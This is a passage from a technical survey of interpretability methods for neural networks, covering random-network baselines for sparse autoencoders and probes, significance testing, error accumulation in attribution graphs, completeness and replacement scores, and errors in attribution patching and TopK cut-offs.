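The most damaging result came from probing, where a dictionary with random directions kept 87% of the normal SAE's advantage over guessing, probably because some of its 73,728 features will separate any two classes by chance. For the dictionary that stayed near its starting point, feature descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the normal SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

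Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. At two of the three layers, every dictionary, trained or not, had an editing score between 0.48 and 0.54, so the similar scores there are weak evidence that the baselines match trained SAEs.

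The decoder that stays near its starting point can also learn more than its description suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept's direction. A feature that starts in a random direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point.

A separate experiment avoids this difficulty by using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, although the artificial features were independent, unlike those in a real model.

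### Control tasks and random networks for probes

A probe can score well because the network computes a property, because the property is already visible in the input, or because the probe has memorised the answers. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test for memorisation. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, which stays the same in every sentence, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity suggests that the probe is flexible enough to have learned the real task by itself.

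A control task leaves the network as it is, so it can't show whether training put the property there. For that, the researcher has to train probes on random networks as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. Apply the whole method to the real network and record a measure of success *T*, such as probe accuracy. Then apply it to *B* random networks, and compute

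*p* = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to BERT, a language model from 2018, with 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on random networks. At the usual threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain the information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives random layers.

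A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. A probe for the coordinates of places explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone and 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network their lead over the random layers was statistically clear. If the probe had been compared only with guessing, the whole result would have been attributed to the trained layers. The choice of random network matters too, because randomising the embeddings as well would have measured the combined effect of the embeddings and the layers.

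### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number, found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis pipeline returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

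The paper argues that interpretability findings are statistical estimates, so researchers should report their uncertainty and test them against specific alternatives. It calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. In its example, a network copies an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two units *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting *B* to 0 leaves every output correct, so *A* alone seems to be the circuit, but setting *A* to 0 instead would suggest *B* alone. Both answers describe a real mechanism that a random network would lack, so the randomisation test can't distinguish them. Setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 is more informative, because the output becomes 1, which an account that mentions only *B* can't explain.

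The paper disputes the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. It argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on what a probe can memorise, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is a fair point about testing, but it is less persuasive about finding the right explanation, since by the paper's own account nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate rival pathways in a large network.

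### What later stages can and cannot restore

Let *z*<sub>1</sub> be the output of a pipeline's first stage and *z*<sub>2</sub> the output of a second stage that uses only *z*<sub>1</sub>. Then

P(*z*<sub>2</sub> | network) = Σ P(*z*<sub>2</sub> | *z*<sub>1</sub>) P(*z*<sub>1</sub> | network),

where the sum runs over all possible values of *z*<sub>1</sub>. If a trained and a random network give the same probabilities for *z*<sub>1</sub>, they also give the same probabilities for *z*<sub>2</sub>, and so on down the chain. Clustering the maps or describing them with a language model can't restore information about the weights that the maps never contained. The result, known as the data processing inequality, also covers partial losses. If the best possible judge can tell from *z*<sub>1</sub> which of two networks produced it 60% of the time, no judge of *z*<sub>2</sub> can do better than 60%.

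A language model describing uninformative maps may still be right by relying on general knowledge, as in the loan example, but it would give the same description for a random network.

The argument requires the outputs to be equally likely under both networks, but the experiments measure only how similar the outputs look. Two maps can look almost identical and still differ in a way that matters. Yona and Greenfeld's findings indicate that guided backpropagation keeps some information about the weights. Comparing many maps can make a small difference detectable. If a score differs between two networks by 0.05 standard deviations on average, one map gives almost no evidence of which network produced it, but the average over 10,000 independent maps differs by five standard errors. The clustering pipeline could therefore recover a signal that is invisible in a single map.

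The limit does not apply to a stage that runs the model again, because it has a new source of information. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this, for example, when they ran tests on edited photographs. In such a pipeline the first stage only suggests what to test, so a worthless first stage leads to wasted tests and missed discoveries.

### Why each stage can pass while the pipeline fails

Suppose a first stage outputs two numbers, one that depends only on the image and one that depends only on the weights. This stage passes the randomisation test because its output changes with the weights. The second stage keeps only the number that depends on the image. It also passes when tested on its own, because random inputs change its output. Together, the two stages produce a result that does not depend on the weights.

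Real pipelines can fail in this way. Randomising the network changes the signs in an integrated gradients map, so the signed map passes the test. If the next stage takes absolute values before clustering, it removes most of this change and may group the maps by the shape of the object. For the SAEs of Heap and colleagues, the scoring stage loses information because it gives similar scores to features with very different entropies. A report that most features in a model have good descriptions could then be equally true of a random network.

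The remedy is to run the whole pipeline on random networks and compare the final outputs, using the same formula for *p*. This takes little compute for saliency maps but much more for dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so training SAEs on 20 random networks would take about 240 GPU-hours for a single layer.

A fully random network is also too easy a comparison for the circuit pipeline. It can't add 36 and 59, so its attribution graph would look obviously wrong, and the pipeline would pass even if many details of its accounts of the trained network were false. Randomising one block of layers at a time is a stricter test. If the pipeline places a step of the addition in a certain block, and still places it there after that block is randomised, that part of its account doesn't come from the block's trained weights.

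## How errors grow across layers in attribution graphs

In the circuit pipeline, errors can accumulate within a single stage. The replacement model has transcoders at every layer, so an error in an early layer can pass through a dozen or more layers before it reaches the output. The damage depends on how later layers respond to the error, and measuring reconstruction error one layer at a time doesn't show this.

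### Features that write to many layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

*ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*≤ℓ</sub> *W*<sub>*k*→ℓ</sub>*a<sub>k</sub>*,

where *a<sub>k</sub>* contains the feature values at layer *k* and *W*<sub>*k*→ℓ</sub> is the decoder from layer *k* to layer ℓ. This lets one feature do work that separate transcoders would spread over several. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT needed only features at layer 1. The shorter account is easier to read, although it may reach the right answer by a different route from the model's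 own.

The largest CLT for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Both figures assume that every layer receives the correct input, which isn't the case when the replacement model runs without error nodes. If *e*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the error in the residual stream at layer ℓ, then for small errors

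*e*<sub>ℓ+1</sub> ≈ (*I* + *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>)*e*<sub>ℓ</sub> + *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>,

where *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the new reconstruction error and *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> describes how the layer's output responds to a small change in its input. The identity matrix *I* is there because the residual stream carries old errors forward unchanged.

A simple example shows how much the final error depends on *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. Suppose each of 17 layers multiplies the old error by *g* and adds a new error of size 1 in the same direction. The final error is 8.3 if *g* = 0.9, 17 if *g* = 1, and 40.5 if *g* = 1.1. If *g* = 1 but the new errors point in unrelated directions, their squares add up, and the total is √17, or about 4.1. The same reconstruction error per layer can lead to final errors that differ by a factor of about ten.

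The replacement model's next token matched the original's only about half the time on a deliberately hard test. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

### An exact copy for one prompt

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use the version with error nodes and fixed attention patterns, which they call the local replacement model. They also fix the divisors that normalise activations before each layer. The only nonlinear parts left are the features' activation functions, so the input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

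The connection strength in the edge formula *A* = *a<sub>s</sub>w*<sub>*s→t*</sub> is

*w*<sub>*s→t*</sub> = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> *d*<sub>*s*,ℓ</sub><sup>T</sup> *J*<sub>ℓ→*t*</sub> *u<sub>t</sub>*.

Here *d*<sub>*s*,ℓ</sub> is the direction that feature *s* writes at layer ℓ, and *u<sub>t</sub>* is the direction that feature *t* reads. The matrix *J*<sub>ℓ→*t*</sub> links the two through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns, and the sum runs from the layer of *s* to the one before *t*. For example, if *s* has an activation of 2 and writes to two of these layers, and their terms in the sum are 0.3 and 0.1, the edge has weight 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8.

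The local replacement model can respond wrongly to a change because its error nodes are constants. Suppose an MLP computes *y* = *x* and its transcoder computes 0.7*x*. At *x* = 10, the error node supplies the missing 3, and both models output 10. If *x* rises to 11, the original outputs 11 and the local replacement model outputs 7.7 + 3 = 10.7. It reproduces only 70% of the change, and three such layers in a row would reproduce 0.7³, or about 34%, of the change. A larger change may also switch features on or off, and the edges don't describe that effect.

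### Pushing both models

Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects at each later layer. They shifted the activations in random directions, in directions that features read, and in the way that changing an earlier feature would shift them. They consider the last kind the most realistic.

One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the cosine is *c* and the replacement model's effect is *q* times as long as the original's, then

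normalised squared error = 1 + *q*² − 2*qc*.

With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 1, this gives exactly 0.4. The two averages are therefore consistent with an effect that is about the right size but points in a somewhat wrong direction, although *q* = 0.6 would fit equally well.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the predicted effect gets worse gradually, but its size can become badly wrong. If the cosine similarity between the predicted and true effects were still 0.8 but the predicted effect were twice the true size, the normalised error would be 1.8, compared with 1 for predicting no effect.

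Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed divisors cause the errors in size. Suppose someone adds a perpendicular vector of equal length to an activation. The activation becomes √2 times as long, so the original model divides it by a larger number, and the next layer receives the added vector at 71% of its former strength. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor and passes the added vector on at full strength. This exaggeration could grow at every layer.

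Larger dictionaries made the predicted sizes less accurate and the predicted directions slightly less accurate, even though they reconstructed activations better. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error than the CLT after one layer, but in the largest versions their errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. All these comparisons hold attention patterns fixed in the original model too, so they leave out any effect a change would have by redirecting attention. The graphs probably predict the original model less well when its attention is free to change.

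The graphs did better in another test. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The graphs' predicted influence had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This correlation compares rankings, so it can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong.

Some of the agreement also comes from the method itself. With attention fixed, switching off a feature almost has to produce the effect that its direct edge describes, because both are the same linear calculation. Indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, are the informative cases, but the 0.72 covers direct effects as well. It is good evidence that a graph can help researchers decide which features to test, but weak evidence that they can read the size of an effect from an edge.

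The interventions in the published case studies are similarly coarse. Researchers usually change a group of features at once, check the direction of the effect, and use the range of layers where the effect is strongest. They often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changes too little. We would expect this if the features in the graph account for only part of the mechanism.

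### Two scores for the missing part

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features instead of error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the formulas in full. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that the shares entering each node add up to 1. The influence *B<sub>v</sub>* of node *v* on the output is the sum over all paths from *v* to the output, where each path counts as the product of its shares. The output itself has *B* = 1. Then

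replacement = Σ *B<sub>v</sub>* over the prompt tokens,

completeness = Σ *B<sub>v</sub>f<sub>v</sub>* / Σ *B<sub>v</sub>* over the features and the output,

where *f<sub>v</sub>* is the share of node *v*'s input that doesn't come from error nodes.

Equivalently, we can picture a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walk moves to an input with probability equal to that input's share, and it stops when it reaches a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the walk stops at a prompt token. Completeness is the expected number of steps that don't land on an error node, divided by the expected total number of steps.

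For example, suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% from a prompt token and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A walk back from the output has 1.9 steps on average, of which 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62 avoid error nodes, so completeness is 1.62/1.9, or about 0.85.

The scores are linked by the length of the walk. A walk can take at most one step to an error node, because it stops there. The expected number of such steps is therefore 1 − replacement, and it also equals the average length *n* times the share of steps that end at error nodes:

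1 − replacement = *n* × (1 − completeness).

This holds exactly for every graph. In the example, 0.28 = 1.9 × 0.147.

Neither score measures how much an error node contributes to a feature's net input. Suppose a feature has edges of +5 and −5 from two other features and +1 from an error node. The error node accounts for only 1/11 of the influence, but it supplies the whole net input because the other two edges cancel.

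### Small losses on long paths

Ameisen and colleagues report the scores and path lengths in the table for two kinds of transcoder with 10 million features each. The last column is a rough prediction that isn't theirs. It assumes that each step avoids error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, independently of the other steps, so the product rule applies along a path.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Mean path length | Replacement | Completeness to the power of path length |
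|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The match is close, but it may be partly luck. Ameisen and colleagues list the path lengths beside the graphs for a prompt about capital cities, and the scores beside the graphs for a prompt about telephoning patent examiners. They don't say clearly whether the numbers are averages or apply only to those graphs. Shi and colleagues treat the numbers as general properties of the two transcoders. If each number applies only to a single graph, the calculation combines path lengths from one prompt with scores from another.

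The exact relation avoids this problem because it needs only the scores. It gives average walk lengths of 1.95 and 2.86 steps. These averages are lower than the reported path lengths, which is plausible because they include walks that end early at an error node, whereas the reported lengths cover only paths that start at prompt tokens.

In both calculations, path length accounts for most of the difference in replacement score. If the per-layer transcoders had paths of 2.3 steps and the same completeness, the rough formula would give a replacement score of 0.56 instead of 0.40. Shi and colleagues offer the same explanation, that shorter paths have fewer chances to reach error nodes.

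Zhuo and colleagues report clearer averages from 100 prompts on the language model Qwen3-8B-Base. They compared four CLTs that choose their active features differently. Per-Layer TopK activates ten features in each of the 36 layers. Cross-Layer TopK activates the same total number of features but can use more of them in difficult layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares its total across a batch of training tokens and uses fixed thresholds after training. The fourth CLT uses JumpReLU.

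| CLT | Active features per token | FVU | Completeness | Replacement | Walk length from the exact relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 | 3.9 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 | 4.0 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 | 3.8 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 | 4.0 |

The walk lengths are approximate because the relation holds for each individual graph, and the scores used here are averages. Even at a completeness of 0.90, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, because 10% is lost at each of about four steps. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on the smaller models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which again implies about four steps.

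With four steps, a replacement score of 0.9 would require a completeness of 0.975, so the share of influence from error nodes at each step would have to fall from about 10% to 2.5%. Error falls slowly as dictionaries grow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered the FVU by about 11%. If the influence of error nodes fell at the same rate, a fourfold reduction would take about 5,800 times as many features. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the fourfold range of sizes they tested, and a better training method could change the rate, but it suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't solve the problem soon.

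Assuming the same loss rate at every step is also a simplification. With ten features in every layer, the FVU was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK moved features to the middle layers, which lowered the FVU there by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points but raised it in the last nine layers.

Averages can also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a model refused a request for malware when the request was written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace the refusal back to its source. In a companion report cited by Shi and colleagues, Anthropic researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *The Circuits Research Landscape*,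 a joint report from five organisations, that in many cases error nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

### Removing the error nodes

The scores measure how much influence passes through error nodes, but not what would happen without them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this with a related method that uses SAEs instead of transcoders. They applied SAEs to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and treated both features and SAE errors as nodes. They then kept the nodes with the largest estimated effect on a task, such as choosing the right verb after "The athlete that the managers like".

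To test a circuit *C*, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured *m*(*C*), the model's average preference for the correct verb form. With *M* as the full model and ∅ as the model with every node at its average,

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)).

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Faithfulness here has a narrower meaning than usual because it concerns only the output.

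About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 neurons, respectively, to explain half. But one error node holds an entire vector, so Marks and colleagues also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream "severely disrupts the model" and limited the performance any circuit could reach. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. A likely reason is that a residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything earlier layers have passed on, while an MLP SAE reconstructs only what one layer adds.

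The circuits that Marks and colleagues explained in detail had 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. They kept these circuits small so that people could label every node, so the labelled circuits account for only about a fifth of the measured behaviour. They also left the first third of each circuit out of their tests, because early nodes often respond to particular words that were absent from the test sentences. Errors in those layers therefore don't affect the scores.

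A later replication on Gemma-2-2B also found that removing residual-stream errors did far more damage than removing other errors. When the researchers transferred these errors from one sentence to another, the model shifted towards the verb form that suited the sentence the errors came from. This suggests that the errors contain information about the particular sentence and do more than keep activations within their normal range.

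The replication also revealed a problem with averaging faithfulness over prompts. When the full model scores the correct verb only slightly above the wrong one, the denominator of the formula is close to zero and the faithfulness score can take almost any value. Suppose one prompt has *m*(*C*) = 0.9, *m*(*M*) = 0.3 and *m*(∅) = 0.1, and another has *m*(*C*) = 2.5, *m*(*M*) = 5 and *m*(∅) = 0. Their faithfulness scores are 4 and 0.5, which average 2.25, even though the circuit does only half as well as the model on the prompt where the model scores the correct verb far above the wrong one. Averaging the three quantities before dividing, as Marks and colleagues define the measure, gives a more sensible 0.63.

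A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833 over all 50,538 prompts. The mean fell to 0.526 when the researchers kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb. This filter removed unstable scores but also changed the sample, so some of the fall may reflect a real difference between the two sets of prompts. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so few of them had a faithfulness near the mean.

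### When better reconstruction does not help

Reconstruction errors create the error nodes in a graph. For transcoders of the same design, Lindsey and colleagues found a strong correlation between lower reconstruction error and higher replacement scores. The correlation is less useful for choosing between designs. When Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs, JumpReLU had the highest FVU but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes through the graph.

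Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they added skip connections, which are linear routes that bypass the sparse features, to per-layer transcoders. On GPT-2, this reduced the reconstruction error but not the influence of error nodes. A skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything it reproduces improves the reconstruction error, but only the part that originates in features improves the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, skip connections were useful on balance.

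They also trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to make the whole replacement model, run without error nodes, predict the same next tokens as the original. This reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, from 0.33 to 0.20. The FVU hardly changed, but the graphs became slightly less complete, with the replacement score dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

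Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) reported a larger mismatch between KL divergence and fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. This replacement had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a much higher FVU. Adding further terms to the replacement reduced the FVU without improving the KL divergence. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

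The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, whereas transcoders are ordinarily trained for reconstruction. Even so, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders with a similar number of active features, although they did not trail graphs built from TopK transcoders in the same way.

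Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the transcoders' derivatives with those of the MLPs. Derivatives bear directly on how errors grow because predicting the effect of a change requires the right derivative, while a good reconstruction requires only the right output for a given input. The transcoders matched the MLPs' derivatives mainly through features that nearly copied single neurons. These features made up over half of all feature activity in late layers. The other features didn't match the derivatives and varied more between training runs. In late layers, the most active neurons alone, without the linear map, matched the derivatives at least as well as the full transcoder. This may help explain why larger dictionaries in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments could reconstruct better without predicting the effects of a push any better.

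### From a graph to a finished image

Most tests of attribution graphs measure effects on later features or the next token. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) follow the effects through to a finished image. They study FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from noise in four steps. They trained 32 transcoders for its first 16 blocks, one for text and one for the image in each block, and built local replacement models with error nodes, as in the language-model work. Each graph explains one feature at one of the four steps.

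To test a graph, they changed the features it identified, usually at all four steps, and let the generator finish the picture. The effect passed through 41 later blocks that the graphs don't cover, so the result depended both on errors in the graph and on how those blocks responded. For ten of these experiments, annotators compared the pictures without knowing which ones came from an altered model. Five experiments had three annotators each, whose pairwise agreement was 0.71 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

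In one experiment, researchers tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same limit on changes, changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target. The graphs therefore contained useful information that a simpler selection method missed, and enough of it survived to affect the final picture.

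The experiments don't measure a graph's total error, because an intervention can succeed even if many of the other edges are wrong. Mazur and colleagues also looked through roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and pursued the ones that suggested a testable hypothesis. They chose these graphs before knowing whether the interventions would work, which avoids the worst kind of selection, but the results still describe promising graphs rather than typical ones.

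## Errors from shortcuts, cut-offs and selection

Errors in an attribution graph usually grow a little at each layer, but a cut-off can enlarge an error in a single step, because a small change in an item's score can decide whether it is kept in full or dropped. The circuit pipeline has many cut-offs. A dictionary activates only features with high enough scores, analysts prune graphs to the most influential parts, and a circuit contains only the components or connections that scored well.

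Suppose 1,000 components have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst sets every score below 0.9 to zero. If each score is wrong by 0.01, up or down at random, about five components wrongly end up above the cut-off and about five below it. The squared errors add up to 0.1 before the cut-off is applied and about 8 afterwards, because each of the ten misplaced components is now wrong by about 0.9. If the original errors were a tenth as large, only one component would be misplaced on average, but it would still be wrong by about 0.9, so the cut-off would multiply the total squared error by about 800 instead of 80.

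### Attribution patching

Many of these scores come from a shortcut. The exact method is activation patching, here of one component at a time. If *a* is the component's activation on the original (clean) prompt, *a*′ is the patched-in activation from a contrasting prompt, and *L* measures the output, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", then

exact effect = *L*(*a*′) − *L*(*a*).

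This takes a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a straight-line estimate,

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*,

where the derivative comes from the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

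Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the estimate misses important components. One is that the attention weights saturate, which makes the gradient almost zero. Their corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates that the second effect lowers the output by 9.99, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundred times too small. AtP* therefore repeats the estimate once per layer, each time with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values, because an accidental cancellation is unlikely to occur in every repetition.

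Researchers can then patch the top-ranked components exactly. This removes components that the estimate overrated, but it doesn't test those that the estimate wrongly ranked low. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining components to get a statistical upper bound on the size of any effect they missed.

Other corrections deal with errors that arise in the rest of the network. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied attention heads and MLP neurons and traced most of the error to nonlinear responses downstream. To correct it, they add the second-order term ½(*a*′ − *a*)<sup>T</sup>*H*(*a*′ − *a*), where *H* contains the second derivatives of *L*, and they can split the correction into smaller steps. They compare this with integrated gradients along the path from *a* to *a*′. The table gives the mean error for the five components with the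 largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

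A single second-order step made the estimates worse on Pythia-410M, where the change in activation was too large for such a step. On the factual task, even the best methods left an error of about 40%.

A cut-off can exclude a component whose effect has been underestimated. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. A circuit made of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would leave it out, and no later stage would label or test it. Adding the second-order term to the estimate moved the head up to 12th.

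Much of the error in attribution patching is systematic, so averaging over many prompts doesn't remove it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of many components share a sign within a prompt, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. A few exact measurements can therefore correct many estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, they tested 256 neurons per layer exactly, including a representative sample, and shifted the estimates for all untested neurons by the sample's median error. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than with testing only the top-ranked neurons for the same amount of time.

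The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Selection may also explain why corrections to effects averaged over many prompts had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues learned these corrections from attention heads with high estimates. The corrections cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on the Mary-and-John task.

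### Features that switch on and off

In a TopK dictionary, the cut-off is the *k*th highest score, which changes with the input. Suppose *k* = 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. A small intervention in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. The second feature's value then drops from 3.0 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 3.0. An attribution graph that contains only the originally active features predicts a drop of 0.1 in the second feature and no change in the third.

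*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with each pair covering neighbouring layers. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When this happened, the features that entered or left the active set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature values. The value of a typical feature in this group changed 6 to 10 times as much as the score that determines whether it is active.

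Li calls the distance a score must move before its feature switches on or off the feature's margin, and proposes a margin graph that applies the cut-off again. Let *p* be the original scores, *f* the original feature values and *d* the changes in score that the derivatives predict. Then

attribution graph: *f̂* = *f* + *Pd*,

margin graph: *f̂* = TopK(*p* + *d*),

where *P* keeps only the entries for features that were active before the intervention. The margin graph is exact if the part of the model between the two dictionaries responds linearly to the intervention. The table gives the median error in the predicted change after setting one feature to zero. An error of 0 is exact, and predicting no change at all scores 1.

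| Dictionaries | Attribution graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Most of the improvement comes from moving the cut-off. Li also tried predicting every feature's score while keeping the old cut-off. Across three strengths of intervention on the first pair, the error was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

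In the ReLU dictionaries, features switching on or off caused little error by itself. At least one feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU feature's value rises smoothly from zero. The large errors come from the jump at the TopK cut-off. The ReLU and TopK dictionaries also differed in their training, so this single comparison was not a controlled experiment, but the result agrees with the mathematics. JumpReLU dictionaries should have the same problem as TopK, since their features jump from zero to a positive threshold.

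When Li switched off all 16 active features at once on the first pair, the margin graph did slightly worse than the attribution graph, with an error of 0.670 against 0.631. The margin graph was also slower than rerunning the model at typical numbers of interventions. On one GPU, the 48 interventions at a position took 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph and 2.9 milliseconds by rerunning.

Cut-offs also exaggerate how much graphs depend on the random seed. Li trained SAEs from several seeds and rewrote one dictionary's directions as combinations of a few directions from another. This recovered 85% of the first dictionary's graph, measured by squared weights, when all of the second dictionary's features were available, but only 47% when it was limited to active features. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off made up 73% of the difference, while adding back a random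 10% made up 11%. Two graphs may therefore look different partly because similar features fall just above the cut-off in one dictionary and just below it in the other.

### When a better stage gives a worse result

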